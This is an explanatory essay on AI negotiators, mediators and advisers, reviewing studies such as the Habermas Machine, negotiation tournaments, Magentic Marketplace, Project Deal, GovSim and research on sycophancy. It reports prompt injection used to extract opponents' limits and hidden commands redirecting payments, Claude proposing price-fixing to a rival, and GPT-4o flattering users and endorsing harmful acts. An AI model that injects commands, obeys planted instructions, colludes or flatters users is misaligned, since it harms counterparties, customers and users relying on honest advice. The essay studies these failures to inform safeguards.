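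Krier expects deposits and reputation to settle most small debts, but he still wants courts available in case the trucking company refuses to pay its fee. He also accepts that bargaining can't deal with everything. Someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen won't bargain, and Krier thinks governments should forbid risks of that kind.

### Private information

Some obstacles remain no matter how clever the advisers are. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to $60, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller's adviser may claim a minimum of $55 while the buyer's adviser claims a maximum of $45, and they fail to reach a deal that would have suited both.

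A mediator could remove the temptation to lie by charging the buyer the seller's figure, $40, and paying the seller the buyer's figure, $60. Neither could then get a better price by exaggerating, but the mediator would lose $20. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no set of rules can secure every worthwhile deal unless an outsider adds money or someone forces the parties to take part.

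If each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100, the best possible rules allow a sale only when the buyer's figure is at least $25 above the seller's. The machine would therefore go unsold. Under these rules, 44 per cent of worthwhile deals would fail, though these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gains.

Forethought accepts that advisers will sometimes do better by misleading a mediator, and hopes to design systems in which this is rare, gains little or is hard to plan. AI could also let others check some private information. If a fish farmer says his filter costs $900 a month to run, an auditor can look at his bills, but no similar records show how much someone loves the view from their house.

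### Holdouts and unequal wealth

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately tells the club's software the least they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same amount. Krier says owners do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and wouldn't increase anyone's payment.

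That is true for most members but not for the one who wants the most. If three owners would accept $20,000, $30,000 and $80,000, a common price must be at least $80,000 to satisfy them all. If the third owner claims to want $100,000, all three receive $100,000, provided the developer will pay $300,000 in total. The developer could prevent this by setting a fixed price that the owners can't influence, but would then lose the deal if that price was below $80,000.

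Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim. At 1 per cent a year, an owner who said that only $10 million would make up for a new building would owe $100,000 annually. This would soon discourage bluffing, but it would also punish a pensioner who truly wouldn't move for any sum. He would also make a group that blocks a building compensate the people who lose by it, such as tenants facing higher rents. That might be fair, but it would take away part of the homeowners' right to refuse as well as change how people bargain.

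Krier agrees that bargaining can't decide who starts with which rights, because those rights affect who gets rich and what people can afford to ask for. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. If residents of a poor street would accept truck fumes for $1 and residents of a rich street want $10, the trucks will use the poor street. Krier would start from existing law, leave changes to democratic politics, and settle some questions by equal votes instead of payments.

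He also proposes public vouchers so that everyone can afford a capable agent, and expects the technology to become cheap, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A reader replied that AI agents might differ in ability far more than people do. Shahidi and colleagues think that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its user buys, though with diminishing returns. Either way, a voucher gives a poor family a better negotiator but no extra money to help it refuse a bad offer. Such families would probably benefit more from Krier's idea that 10,000 residents' agents could form a bargaining group within moments. As a group, poor neighbours can hold out for a price close to what the site is worth to the factory instead of undercutting one another.

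### Rulers who can't bind themselves

Suppose the King of the Lake promises to take only $100 a month from each farm. If the owners believe him, they run their filters and keep $600 each, and he collects $100,000. But once each owner has earned $700, the king could take all of it. If they expect him to, they won't run the filters, and he will collect nothing. Everyone, including the king, would prefer the first outcome. Good advisers could explain this to them all, but it wouldn't help, because nobody on the lake can make him keep his word.

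Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that bargaining doesn't rid politics of wasteful policies because no outside body can force the holders of political power to honour their agreements, as a court can with private parties. A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports the idea. People reached better results when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required giving up some power.

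Krier's answer is to expose broken promises and impose consequences for them. AI systems could audit public spending, look for signs of corruption and record what the government had promised. This would help where voters, judges or soldiers can still act on what they learn, but it would help less under a ruler who controls the auditors. An AI could bind such a ruler only if he couldn't retrain it or switch it off, but then some of his power would have passed to the AI or to whoever controls it.

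### Cartels and coups

The farms could raise the price of fish just as effectively with the same kind of contract they use to clean the lake. Today, a thousand farms would struggle to agree on a price and catch anyone who undercut it, so transaction costs protect their customers. An AI adviser loyal to its owner has good reason to propose both contracts. Claude, for example, suggested price-fixing to a rival vending-machine business.

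Forethought warns that its tools could also serve criminal gangs, AI companies that collude against the public, and people planning a coup. Anyone the coup planners approach may report them, but a confidential matchmaking service could find them sympathetic officers before they had to reveal themselves. Making everybody's wishes public would prevent this, but would also help governments and companies spy on people. Forethought doesn't claim to know how to balance these risks.

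Forethought nevertheless thinks that some of these tools would do more good than harm, partly because the public could use them to organise against cartels and plotters. Large, scattered groups such as consumers have the most to gain from easier coordination, since small groups with a clear common interest can often organise already. But it also expects businesses to adopt the tools before diplomats do, and wealthy users before the wider public, so cartels might be better organised than their customers for a while.

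In Krier's scheme, an agent serves its user only within the law, so it should refuse to fix prices. But if agents can negotiate in secret and then forget what they discussed, regulators may never learn that one of them broke the rule. One possible safeguard is to let agents keep their users' private information secret but require them to publish any agreement between competitors. Fish farmers could safely publish a promise to run their filters, but publishing a promise to raise prices would invite a lawsuit.

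## How well do AI mediators and negotiators work when tested?

Researchers have run many tests of whether AI can help people, or other AIs, reach an agreement, but far fewer of whether the parties would keep it.

### Helping groups agree

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

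A group usually has five members. Each privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the machine uses those predictions to pick the most promising statements. The members rank these, criticise the winner in private, and then rank a revised set. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

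The researchers compared the machine with human mediators, one chosen at random from the members of each of 75 groups. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, which helped their ratings, but members still agreed with them more than with the human mediators' statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what people had said.

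Mediation also changed some minds. Tessler's team measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, as if one person in every fifth group had joined the majority. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions didn't move, so the mediation itself seems to matter. It may not matter whether the mediator is an AI, because opinions converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

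The machine mostly didn't produce agreement by ignoring the minority. In divided groups, dissenters made up 29 per cent of members on average. Their views received a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The researchers then repeated the exercise over three weekly sessions with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. These participants heard no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts, so the final statement may be well written but repeat a false belief that the group started with.

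Endorsing a statement is also much easier than making a deal. Nobody in these groups had to give anything up, and nothing happened as a result of their agreement. A thousand fish farmers could all endorse a statement about clean water and still switch off their filters.

Independent replications are hard to find. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a January 2026 essay, says that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such systems work. Critics have mostly objected to the systems' aim rather than testing their performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of these objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought debate should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that any choice of what to optimise assumes a view of what debate is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM,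 accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate.

That last point matters for keeping agreements as well as for democracy. In Ostrom's experiments, talking helped students cooperate even when they couldn't punish one another. The Habermas Machine deals with each person separately, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this gives people less chance to build relationships. It might therefore help a group find an agreement but leave its members less likely to keep it than if they had talked to one another. Because the Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and come back, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save people time, but those who don't take part in a discussion have less chance to be persuaded by it.

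### Negotiating tournaments

To test AI bargaining, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a used chair, a tenancy and a job. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed.

Friendly agents reached more deals. This left them better off overall when there were several issues to trade against one another, though they gave more away in each deal. Forceful agents took a larger share of a smaller total. The agent that took the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that tricked opposing AIs into revealing what they would accept. But it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for the impression it left, which lowered its final score. The overall winner prepared thoroughly before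 each negotiation and guarded its notes against such tricks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and still ranked near the top for its own share.

Decent agents did well in the tournament partly because its organisers awarded points for decency. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so the agent that used tricks never lost business because of its reputation. In a real market, it would lose business only if later partners could find out what it had done.

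Specialised programs may negotiate better than language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models against purpose-built negotiating programs. Against the two strongest programs, one based on optimisation and the other on machine learning, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and better in none. Someone who uses a language model because it can follow instructions in plain language may therefore lose to a firm with a specialised program.

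Skill at asking may also matter less than people expect. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) paired agents that wanted something with agents that held it. The choice of holder accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in how much was handed over, and the choice of asker for only 4 per cent, even when the agents most likely to exaggerate this difference were left out. On the lake, an owner whose adviser argues well might still fail to persuade neighbours whose advisers tend to refuse.

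### A market full of agents

Krier hoped that agents would bargain with thousands of others at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this at Microsoft in a simulated market where up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an AI agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish, outdoor seating and live music, and the agent had to find the cheapest restaurant that offered all three.

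When each customer's agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading companies' models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Raising the number of search results from three to a hundred cut the customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

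The agents tended to stop at the first acceptable offer. The first offer to arrive won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. The agents were meant to make bargaining easier, but this habit created the conditions for a new race, because a restaurant would gain more by answering faster than by cooking better, and its rivals would have to answer faster too.

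Some businesses also cheated by putting false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but hidden commands often got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the businesses that used them. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may not have some of these faults. The market was also static, so customers' agents couldn't learn to avoid a restaurant that had fooled them.

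### Do people with weaker agents get worse deals?

Stronger AI negotiators got better deals than weaker ones in every trial that has compared them directly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, giving the seller a weaker agent lowered the average price by 7 to 14 per cent, and giving the buyer a weaker agent raised it by 1 to 2 per cent. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect house sales.

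Weaker agents also made mistakes more basic than poor haggling. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Some buyers' agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less hard, so users might do better by understating their budget.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators with real people and goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard he already owned, but 46 per cent said they would pay for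 such a service.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in all, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

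The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 was exactly fair. Of the 28 who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. But the only version that led to real exchanges used Opus for everyone, so none of Haiku's deals were carried out. People who had lost real money might have examined their deals more closely. They would still have struggled to tell that they had done worse, since a seller doesn't normally learn what a better agent would have got for the same bike.

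Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor test of whether an agent serves its user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead compares agents' deals with the deals game theory predicts for ideal bargainers, which shows when an agent has given value away or lost it through delay.

Equal access to the best model might not remove the gap either. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results were at least as unequal as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Imas and colleagues call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025). Anthropic notes that its own finding about aggressive instructions points somewhat the other way. If Imas and colleagues are right, Krier's public vouchers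 would need to come with help in instructing agents.

### Sharing a fishery

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the usual test of whether AIs can restrain themselves. In it, language models share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, and in each of up to 12 rounds every agent decides how much to take. Whatever is left doubles, up to 100, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5.

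In GovSim, five agents can take 10 units each every round, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If one of them takes 11 and the others still take 10, the lake holds 98 units after the first round, then 94, 86, 70 and 38, and it is empty in the sixth. The greedy agent ends up with at most 66 units, but would have had 120 over the twelve rounds by taking 10. GovSim is therefore an easier test than Alexander's lake, because a greedy agent in GovSim gains only if the others take less, while an owner who switches off a filter in Alexander's lake gains whatever the others do.

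Even so, only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept the resource going, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). The others failed mostly because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of what they took. This seems like a problem smarter models would solve, and agents did better in a later study that made them consider future consequences explicitly.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so. It also cites SanctSim, an experiment in which agents could join an institution whose members paid to punish free-riders. Reasoning models stayed out and free-rode more often than other models did, and both they and their groups earned less. A model that calculates well can work out that punishing someone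 costs it money now and mostly benefits others.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents govern their own fishery. After each catch, they discussed rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. A rule could fine an agent for overfishing, transfer fish between agents, or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group but voted them down. Longer reasoning and starting with a stocked treasury each helped somewhat.

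Ostrom's students, by contrast, did very well when they chose their own fines. The comparison is loose because the games differed, and some of the agents' choices may reflect well on them. In the hardest version, the lake couldn't feed all five agents, so a law that saved the group might have meant expelling someone. The agents sometimes sacrificed one another or themselves while voicing ethical concerns, and the researchers could make them more or less willing to make these sacrifices. How a group of AIs governs a shared resource may therefore depend a lot on their developers' choices.

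### Promises written in code

Agents might keep their promises better if they could read one another's programs, as in the games that Tennenholtz studied. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) asked language models to write programs for such games. The best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about these programs. When they played, they wrote code that analysed their opponent's code and adapted to it.

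This shows that current models have the skill the theory requires, but they can also use it to find and exploit a trusting opponent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) warns that even when each side sees exactly how the other works, the result of a single game can be surprising and hard to explain. These games also guarantee that each player runs the program it shows, whereas a company could show a rival one program and run another.

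### Delegating to a machine

Delegating a decision to an agent is a weaker form of commitment, since the agent will follow its plan even if its owner later has second thoughts. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, 2021) tested this in a game where players contribute to a common fund and risk losing the rest of their money if the group misses a target. People cooperated more when an agent played for them. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed humans and agents, and people expected agents to contribute less than humans would.

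*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews this and related experiments. Delegating seems to help people stay committed to the target after a bad first round, even when they are allowed to change their agent's plan. But some players gained much more than others, which may explain why most said they would rather have played without an agent. People might refuse agents that make the group richer if they feel that using them lets others take advantage.

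Delegation can also make people behave worse. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people could hand their choices in several games to a generative AI. They delegated at least a fifth of decisions in every situation, and did so slightly more often when the other players couldn't see it (42 per cent of decisions) than when they could (38 per cent). Handing over a selfish choice lets a person avoid the blame for it. The experiments differ in many ways, but cooperation seems more likely when delegating requires people to settle on a plan than when it lets them avoid blame.

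### How much of the escape has anyone tested?

Of the five steps in escaping a trap, finding a deal has by far the most evidence behind it. The tests of the Habermas Machine and all the bargaining trials stopped at agreement or soon afterwards. People in Project Deal did have to hand over the goods, but they were colleagues in the same office, so anyone who cheated would have had to face the victim at work. The results on finding a deal are fairly encouraging, with the large exception that better agents make money at the expense of worse ones.

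There is weaker evidence that AI can notice the trap. GovSim tests this in part, and many models failed even though restraint would have left them better off. The evidence on commitment comes from games whose rules make a program or plan binding. Enforcement was tested in simulated groups, which often declined to punish or to pass the laws they needed. Verification is almost untested in these trials, because the agents sharing a fishery could see everyone's past catches and the programs could read each other in full, so none had to detect what another was hiding.

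This pattern fits what Forethought expected. It listed six coordination tools roughly in order of how achievable they seemed with present technology, with help for group discussions first and confidential monitoring last. But the tools near the end of the list matter most when parties can gain by cheating.

A more demanding trial would have people play the fish-farm game for real money, each with an AI adviser that can negotiate a contract. Players could secretly overrule their advisers and switch off their filters, and an AI auditor would try to catch them using records that the players could fake. Comparing the results with groups that had only human help would show how much the AI adds when breaking a promise earns a player $299 a month.

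## Would competition corrupt the advisers, and would people heed them?

In a trial like that, the researchers would choose the advisers, but real fish farmers would choose from companies that compete for customers, so the advisers would be under competitive pressure too. An owner who has just switched off his filter may prefer an assistant that calls him shrewd to one that warns him that the lake is becoming polluted. If owners keep the flattering assistants and cancel the ones that warn them, flattering assistants will spread much as unfiltered farms did.

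Training on user ratings shapes AI advisers faster than customers do by choosing between products. Users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train the next version to give more of the kind of answers people liked. People usually rate advice soon after reading it, before they can know whether it was any good. Training on these ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

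### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. The company trains its models on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and pleases users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

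For example, suppose a candid answer scores 100 for quality and 60 for approval, while a flattering one scores 80 and 70. If approval counts for 40 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 84 to 76. Raising approval's weight to 55 per cent leaves the candid answer ahead, by 78 to 74.5, but raising it by the same amount again, to 70 per cent, puts the flattering answer ahead by 73 to 72.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company caught this change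 within days because it was so noticeable, but milder flattery could last much longer.

### People like being flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, for the milder kind. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. Even an impartial judge would disagree with the forum now and then, but half the time is a lot.

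The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When they took a clear side, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. But the typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 statements, so it openly endorsed roughly one act in ten. That share may understate the problem, since Cheng's team found that people often read neutral answers as approval.

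The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either took their side or challenged them. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments with invented quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had seen flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

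Nobody independently judged the real quarrels, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so part of the gap could come from the critical AI making people more contrite. People's preferences are a clearer warning about competition. They rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and rated their own likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher. These ratings used a seven-point scale and don't translate into 13 per cent more customers, but even a much smaller advantage could matter to a company whose users choose an assistant every day.

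People also struggled to recognise flattery. Participants rated the flattering and critical AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The models often used measured, academic language. When one user admitted to deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" but suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. People trusted advice less when Cheng's team told them it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

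### Ratings from real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their values.

About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for instance by Claude confirming a user's delusion that they were under surveillance. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely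 by making things up outright.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

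The researchers also studied conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it. Users can therefore warn a developer about bad advice they recognise, but they may reward bad advice that has fooled them.

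Instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, a second AI that scores possible answers during training. The researchers gave a standard one, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over the user's judgement. The answers it scored highest were about as likely as the rest to take over that judgement. Its scores therefore didn't reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but they didn't penalise those answers either.

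Competition can also favour honest advisers when customers soon see the results. A trading firm whose assistant praises bad trades will lose money and look for another assistant. Warnings about a race to the bottom are unwelcome and much harder to judge, because they may take years to come true and a business that follows one may still suffer if its competitors don't.

### Advertisers as a second master

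Early in 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT tells people. At about the same time, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of adverts.

A less scrupulous company might find it profitable to break such a promise. Suppose it makes $60 a year from each user, and a manufacturer offers it $20 for every sale of an inferior filter. If a slanted recommendation persuades one user in ten to buy, it brings in an average of $2 per user. The company profits over the year unless the slant drives away more than one user in thirty. The people in Cheng's experiments couldn't tell which adviser was more objective, so perhaps few would notice. Adverts also give a company a reason to prolong conversations, the same incentive that shaped engagement-ranked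 feeds.

### Two rivals with better advisers

Even an adviser that never flatters its user or favours an advertiser can make a rivalry worse. Suppose two companies lobby for a government contract worth $100 million. At first, a company that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win. If one company spends $25 million, the other does best by spending $25 million too. Each then wins half the time and makes $25 million on average after paying for its lobbying.

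Now both companies get advisers that target the money so well that spending twice as much as the other company gives three-to-one odds of winning. Because an extra dollar now does more to win the contract, each company spends about $40 million and makes only $10 million on average. Both end up poorer even though the advice is sound. Economists call this kind of competition a Tullock contest. If the odds are the ratio of the two companies' spending raised to the power *r*, each spends *r* × $25 million, as long as *r* is no more than 2. The new advisers raise *r* from 1 to about 1.6.

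The advisers could instead propose that neither company spend more than $5 million:

| Average profit | Ordinary advisers | Better advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, with no deal | $25 million | $10 million |
| Each company, if both keep the deal | $45 million | $45 million |
| A company that breaks the deal while its rival keeps it | $60 million | $70 million |

Better advisers raise each company's gain from the deal from $20 million to $35 million, but they also raise the gain from breaking it from $15 million to $25 million. If breaking the deal is certain to be detected and brings a fine of more than $25 million, the companies can keep the deal and each make $45 million. If nobody can enforce the deal, each makes $15 million less than it did before the advisers arrived.

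Two governments with better military advisers could face the same problem. The result would be different if the companies competed by improving their product instead of lobbying, because the public would benefit from the extra spending.

### Would people ask, and would the AI answer?

In a debate on the forum LessWrong about the paper by Kulveit's team, participants disagreed over whether honest advice from AIs would save people from disempowerment. One expected people to ask AIs what would happen under different ways of running companies and governments, and to reject any that would leave humans powerless. This participant argued that people would not need to be public-spirited to do this, because shareholders, directors and politicians would ask, and vote accordingly, to keep their own power. The participant allowed that problems requiring coordination might be different.

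A critic asked who would be consulting the AIs, and doubted that today's AIs are aligned with individual people or that anyone is seriously trying to make them so. The critic imagined a wise, polite AI telling its user that humanity is losing power and that the only escape is a massive reform of government. The AI then explains that government-aligned overseers are watching it and that advice on destabilising the government would be illegal, and offers mental health tips instead. The critic also thought leaders have less freedom than the optimists assume, because a chief executive or prime minister largely serves the institution and gets power and status in return.

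Another critic argued that anyone who stopped to take advice would lose to competitors who didn't. In the critic's example, two teams of humans and AIs compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The other asks for the same, provided its humans stay in charge. The first team wins, but its humans are no longer in control. The optimist asked why both teams couldn't survive, and said people can safely leave decisions to AI if they still get to spend the profits.

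The optimist's case is convincing for decisions that one person can make alone. A founder who is about to give an AI permanent control of a company has good reason to ask what will happen, and can refuse to sign. The case is weaker when the person who gets the warning can't act on it alone. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades, yet their joint response still falls far short of what those warnings call for.

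The critic's concern about advisers that aren't free to answer is a separate problem. A citizen might ask a sensible question and be ready to act, but get no useful answer because the AI ultimately obeys somebody else. Some such limits are necessary, since nobody should get help with a violent coup. But an AI that treats every proposal to reform the government as subversion would protect the government from its citizens.

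### A representative for everyone

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes giving every person a capable AI representative aligned with them. It would invest their money as skillfully as anyone else's was invested and pursue their interests as they directed. It would also warn them if, for example, shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt thinks this would solve most of the problem if people got such representatives early enough, though he isn't sure that good ones would arrive before people had lost much of their power.

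Jan Kulveit (2025) disagrees in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies and states would get representatives too, and could pay for more computing power. Today, even the largest company relies on human thinking, so someone who sues it can sometimes outwit its lawyers. A person with a cheap AI would have less chance against a company running the best model with all the computing power it can use.

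Kulveit adds that organisations have more to gain from the change than individuals do. A large company now loses information and time as decisions pass between thousands of employees, but its AIs could share everything and work towards one goal. Citizens' representatives would have as many goals as the citizens themselves. He concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower them, though he would still rather they had representatives than not.

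Anthropic's market trial supports part of his argument, since stronger agents got better prices and the people with weaker ones didn't notice their disadvantage. But a better agent doesn't win every contest. In an election, a citizen with a cheap adviser has as many votes as a billionaire, and can use them well if the adviser is good enough to explain what is at stake.

One reader of Greenblatt's proposal asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots had completely outclassed, since the labourer would have almost nothing to bargain with. The same reader expected governments to insist that every representative put the law first, which would become a problem if a government rewrote the law to keep itself in power. Another reader replied that powerful people are rivals, so some of them might defend the system against the others.

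Duvenaud says that even fully aligned representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective problems in people's favour, though he accepts that AIs working for a person or organisation would naturally start to work on these problems. If he is right on both points, representatives would help most where people also had a way to make agreements binding.

### What AI can talk people into

An adviser might have to persuade people to act as well as inform them. *Who's in Charge?* cites a randomised trial in which Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice, though it did not improve their well-being. This suggests that many people would at least listen to an AI's warning. But following personal advice often requires little sacrifice, whereas a fish farmer who keeps his filter running gives up $299 every month.

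Advertisers and governments could exploit the same willingness, perhaps without telling anyone. An assistant can influence people without arguing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), also described in *Who's in Charge?*, found that when people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, the opinions in their texts shifted. If a voter's assistant drafts a letter to a politician, the letter may express opinions that came from the assistant.

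Even a small bias could matter if an assistant had enough users, because shifting opinion by one percentage point could decide a very close referendum.

In one of Cheng's experiments, flattery influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective. A reputation for objectivity might make honest advice more persuasive too, but a flatterer can have the same reputation. An honest adviser could at least openly tell a fish farmer that it thinks he should sign a pact, give its reasons and let him argue back. That would work only if its owner had let it disagree with him.

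### Keeping advisers loyal and honest

Lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers already owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty: they must put the client's interests first and avoid or disclose conflicts. A similar duty for AI companies could forbid hidden payments like the one for the inferior filter. *Who's in Charge?* compares AI advice to medicine, where doctors have so much influence over patients that their training includes ethics.

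The duty would need to distinguish a user's interests from the wish to hear something pleasant. But an AI that decided for itself what was good for people could also end up overruling them. A company could ask users how blunt they want their adviser to be before a quarrel starts. Greenblatt's representatives would similarly point out likely mistakes unless asked not to.

An adviser's loyalty to its users also doesn't protect anyone else. The two lobbying companies had perfectly loyal advisers, and the members of a cartel would too. Governments would still need rules about what an adviser may do on its user's behalf.

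A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce if users can't tell when a company has broken it, so somebody has to test the advisers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require checks for sycophancy before a model's release. *Who's in Charge?* calls for tests that compare assistants from different companies, and the instructions it used to classify conversations are published so that others can run such tests.

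A badly designed test for flattery could reward excessive blame instead. An AI that blamed everybody would get a perfect score on Cheng's Reddit posts, because the forum had found every poster in the wrong. A better test would include posters the forum had cleared, and reward a model for telling the two groups apart. The testers would also have to keep some questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass without making them more honest in general. Reducing flattery does seem technically possible. Cheng's team did it by modifying models, and found that even making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

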